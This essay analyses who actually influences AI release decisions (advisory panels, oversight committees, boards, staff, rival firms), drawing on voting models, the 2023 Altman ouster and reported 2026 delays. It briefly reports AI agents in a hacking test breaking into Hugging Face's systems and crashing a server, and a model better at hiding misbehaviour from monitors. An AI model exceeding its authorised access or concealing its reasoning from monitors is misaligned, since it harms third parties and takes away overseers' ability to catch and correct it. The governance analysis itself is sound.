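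Suppose each vote to wait lowers the chance of release by the same amount, from 95 percent when nobody votes to wait to 40 percent when all five members do. Each vote changes the chance by 11 percentage points, whoever casts it and however the others vote. The cautious member has the same effect as before, but every other member now has an equal effect.

Leaders might also dismiss a single objection but take two or three seriously. Suppose they release 98 percent of models if nobody objects, and 95, 80, 50, 20 and 5 percent as the number of objections rises from one to five.

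| How leaders use the advice | Cautious member's effect | Each swing member's effect | Each reliable supporter's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They look only at the majority | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Every objection counts equally | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| They discount a lone objection | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the last case, a reliable supporter has more than twice the cautious member's effect. The cautious member is the only one who objects in 80 percent of reviews, and a lone objection lowers the chance of release by 3 points. If a reliable supporter objected too, that chance would fall by another 15 points. The leaders in this example count objections regardless of who made them. If they also noticed that a usual supporter had changed sides, the difference between the two members' effects would probably be larger.

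The minority result therefore applies to an advisory panel only if the panel's recommendation works like a switch. This may be the case where a company has promised to publish the recommendation or needs it before taking a formal step. It is less likely where the chief executive sits in on the discussion.

### Committees and companies further along

A second body can strengthen or weaken the first. Suppose an oversight committee like OpenAI's halts 10 percent of the releases that leaders approve, whatever the advisory panel recommended. This lowers both release rates by a tenth, which reduces the cautious member's effect from 0.11 to 0.10.

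The cautious member's effect grows if the committee instead takes the panel's advice into account. Suppose the committee halts half of the releases that leaders approve against the panel's advice and none of the others. The chance of release after advice to wait falls from 40 to 20 percent, the gap widens to 0.75, and the cautious member's effect rises to 0.15. An adviser without binding power thus gains influence from a body that has such power, if that body learns about the advice. Under OpenAI's framework, the committee has "visibility" into the process and can require reports, but this doesn't guarantee that it hears about every disagreement.

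Competing companies can weaken the influence of everyone involved in a release decision. One reason Anthropic gives for changing its policy in 2026 is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its required safeguards in some circumstances if a rival releases a comparable system without them.

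If each developer's decision is treated as a vote, a single vote for release is enough to make a dangerous capability available. If five developers each independently hold back half the time, one developer's restraint makes a difference only when the other four also hold back, which happens 1 time in 16. An effect of 0.11 on whether one company releases such a model would then be an effect of about 0.007 on whether any company does.

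That figure is probably too low, because developers watch one another. If one company's delay leads others to delay, the total effect could be much larger, as it was for the committee member with a loyal follower. Anthropic has adopted some commitments that apply only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such commitments make each company's restraint depend on the others', which gives the first company to act more influence only if the others are willing to follow.

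### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The best-known decision by an AI company's board shows that formal power can differ greatly from power over results. In November 2023 OpenAI had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outsiders. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman as chair.

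If Altman and Brockman count as votes against, the result was 4–2. Four is the smallest majority of six, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were each decisive.

The decision lasted less than five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, which had invested about 13 billion dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board, made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. Other investors also wanted Altman back. Some had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at about 86 billion dollars, so many employees had money at stake. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

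Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote, so every measure based on the board's voting rule scores them at zero. Their influence came from what they could do after the vote, because the directors could choose the chief executive but could not make anyone work for that person.

Sutskever's vote was decisive on November 17, but it may have lost that power within three days. By November 20 he had signed the employees' letter, but only four directors remained, and if the other three still supported the removal, they had a majority without him. His signature may have had more effect than his vote could, because the staff and the public learned from it that one of the four had abandoned the decision.

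No individual employee had much influence through the letter, because it had more than 700 signatures and one fewer would have made no difference. If the threat would have worked with 400 signatures, the recursive formula gives each of 700 signers an efficacy of 400/700, or 0.57, while each signer's chance of being decisive is zero. Neither figure accounts for timing. People who signed early made it safer for others to sign, so a causal measure would assign them more influence than people who signed after most of the company had.

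The board's formal power did have some effect, though. Altman returned without a board seat and did not regain one until March 2024. He also accepted an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had not anticipated that removing him would destabilise the company. Their vote had a lasting effect on who sat on the board but almost none on who ran the company. The formula for the advisory panel covers both cases if its second factor is the difference a decision makes after everyone has reacted to it.

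A safety committee might still be able to stop a release against the wishes of staff and investors. A delay threatens their jobs and shares much less than the loss of a chief executive did. The authority of OpenAI's committee also now rests partly on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the company can't easily remove it in a few days. The committee may be weaker in its independence. In September 2026, Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. Christiano will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

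### Delays in 2025 and 2026

Several releases have come later than planned, but it is seldom clear who decided to delay them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing a model for people to download and run themselves. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman explaining that the company needed time for more safety tests and that nobody can take such a model back once it is out. OpenAI released it that August. Altman announced the delay, but an adviser, a tester or a committee could have prompted it.

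The clearest evidence about a committee comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial, where Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. It had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. These requests for information changed release dates without any vote to halt, so a count of formal votes would miss most of the committee's effect on timing. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or how the members had voted.

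In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because, it said, early tests meant it could not "rule out" that Astra had Critical skill at cyberattacks, the most dangerous level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

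According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, the company had paused some of its training for two weeks after another set of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the largest on August 28. OpenAI now concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor but was also better at keeping its reasoning from revealing misbehaviour to monitors.

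Supporters of OpenAI's procedure can say that it worked, because a threshold triggered a delay and engineers strengthened the protections before the release. Not For Private Gain objects that the framework was supposed to specify safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, and that OpenAI improvised them instead. Both accounts fit the dates, but neither shows what the advisory group recommended, whether the oversight committee voted, or whether a different vote by anyone would have changed the release.

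Staff seem to have had a direct effect a few weeks later. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The decision came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump and shortly after OpenAI disclosed other incidents, so the company also had other reasons to wait.

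In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI employees had a chance to stop a test of the models' hacking skills and did not take it. On June 27, they traced suspicious activity by AI agents to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company repaired the fault and resumed such tests on July 7. The break-in followed. People well below the board made the decisive judgment, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier problems. If it had not, it could not have known to use its power to halt.

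People who prepare the evidence can have as much influence as people who vote on it. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and spread the work among senior staff in other teams. This wouldn't change any committee member's formal score, but it could change which risks reach the committee and how strongly people present them.

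Anthropic's most important recent decision was about its rules rather than a single model. The company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of risk, but it gave up that unilateral promise in February 2026. In August, Axios reported, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Changing a rule can have more effect than any vote under it. A reviewer who could once appeal to the promise now has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, which leaders can more easily dispute.

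### A letter without a threat to one company

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had more signatures than the November 2023 letter but was much less likely to change a particular decision, because the US government would have to negotiate with other governments before anything changed. The 2023 letter made a single demand of one board, with a consequence for refusing.

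By September, Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. The employees may deserve some of the credit, but the Hugging Face incident had become public a week before their letter and gave both them and their leaders a reason to worry. If both groups responded to the same events, the letter would predict the leaders' change of position without having caused it.

The letter could also have had an effect by changing what executives expected. An executive who knows that hundreds of colleagues favour a slower pace may expect resignations or leaks after a reckless release, and may delay a model before anybody complains. The colleagues would then have influenced the decision without a vote or an explicit threat. This kind of influence is very hard to observe, because the release that would have provoked the protest never happens.

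### Why the influence is hard to measure

Even a complete voting record would cover few decisions. Suppose the advisory panel reviews 20 models and advises release for 16 of them. If the true release rate is 95 percent when the panel advises release and 40 percent when it doesn't, an estimate of this 55-point gap would have a standard error of 25 points, nearly half the gap. Reducing the standard error to 8 points would take 200 reviews, and by then the panel's members, the models and the chief executive might all have changed.

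Estimates of how often members join one another have the same problem. If the swing members side with the cautious member 20 percent of the time, there is about a one in five chance that they do so in no more than two of the 20 reviews. The estimated rate would then be 10 percent or less, below the threshold of 3/23 (about 13 percent) in Ingham and Kolodny's example.

A large gap between release rates doesn't prove that leaders follow advice either, because leaders and panel members read the same test results, and alarming results might persuade both to wait. Suppose leaders would have released only 60 percent of the models the panel advises against, even if it had advised release. The advice then lowers the chance of release for those models by 0.20 instead of 0.55, and the cautious member's effect falls from 0.11 to 0.04, even though the votes and decisions are the same.

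OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of its advisory group and decides each year whether to keep them, which also makes influence harder to measure. In the example, a chief executive who replaces the cautious member with a reliable supporter raises the release rate from 84 to 95 percent for as long as the appointment lasts, but the record would show only a panel that agrees with its leaders. A cautious member who expects not to be reappointed may also save objections for the most serious cases, and so look less cautious but perhaps more persuasive.

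A powerful panel can appear to have no influence if company leaders anticipate its objections. Suppose a company develops 20 models and withdraws four because it expects the panel to reject them. The panel then unanimously approves the other 16. No member's vote is ever decisive, yet without the panel the company might have released all 20. Abizadeh's concept of elicitory power seems to fit such a panel, and applying it requires no dubious assumption about the past. We need only ask what the company would have done if the panel's members had been more lenient.

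These problems are easier to deal with if a company keeps the following records for every model:

- each member's opinion before the discussion, and their final vote;
- what the leaders intended to do before they received the advice, in a sealed note;
- the final decision, any conditions, and the length of any delay;
- models and features that staff withdrew before the formal review, with the reasons;
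- which disagreements and incidents the oversight committee heard about, and when;
- who proposed each appointment, and why members left.

The sealed note would matter most, because it would separate leaders who changed their minds from leaders who had already decided to wait. Opinions recorded before the discussion would help distinguish persuasion from agreement, although members who know their opinions will be read may tailor them to the reader. A company could reduce this problem by giving the records to an outside researcher and publishing only totals after a few years.

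Some of this material may already exist. OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting the reports its advisory group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the Safety and Security Committee has required changes or delays, and what the company told the committee about earlier incidents. Anthropic's risk reports, reviewed by outsiders whom the Trust has approved, could show whether a decision fitted the evidence. To show whether a particular reviewer changed that decision, the reports would also have to include what the company had planned to do before the review.
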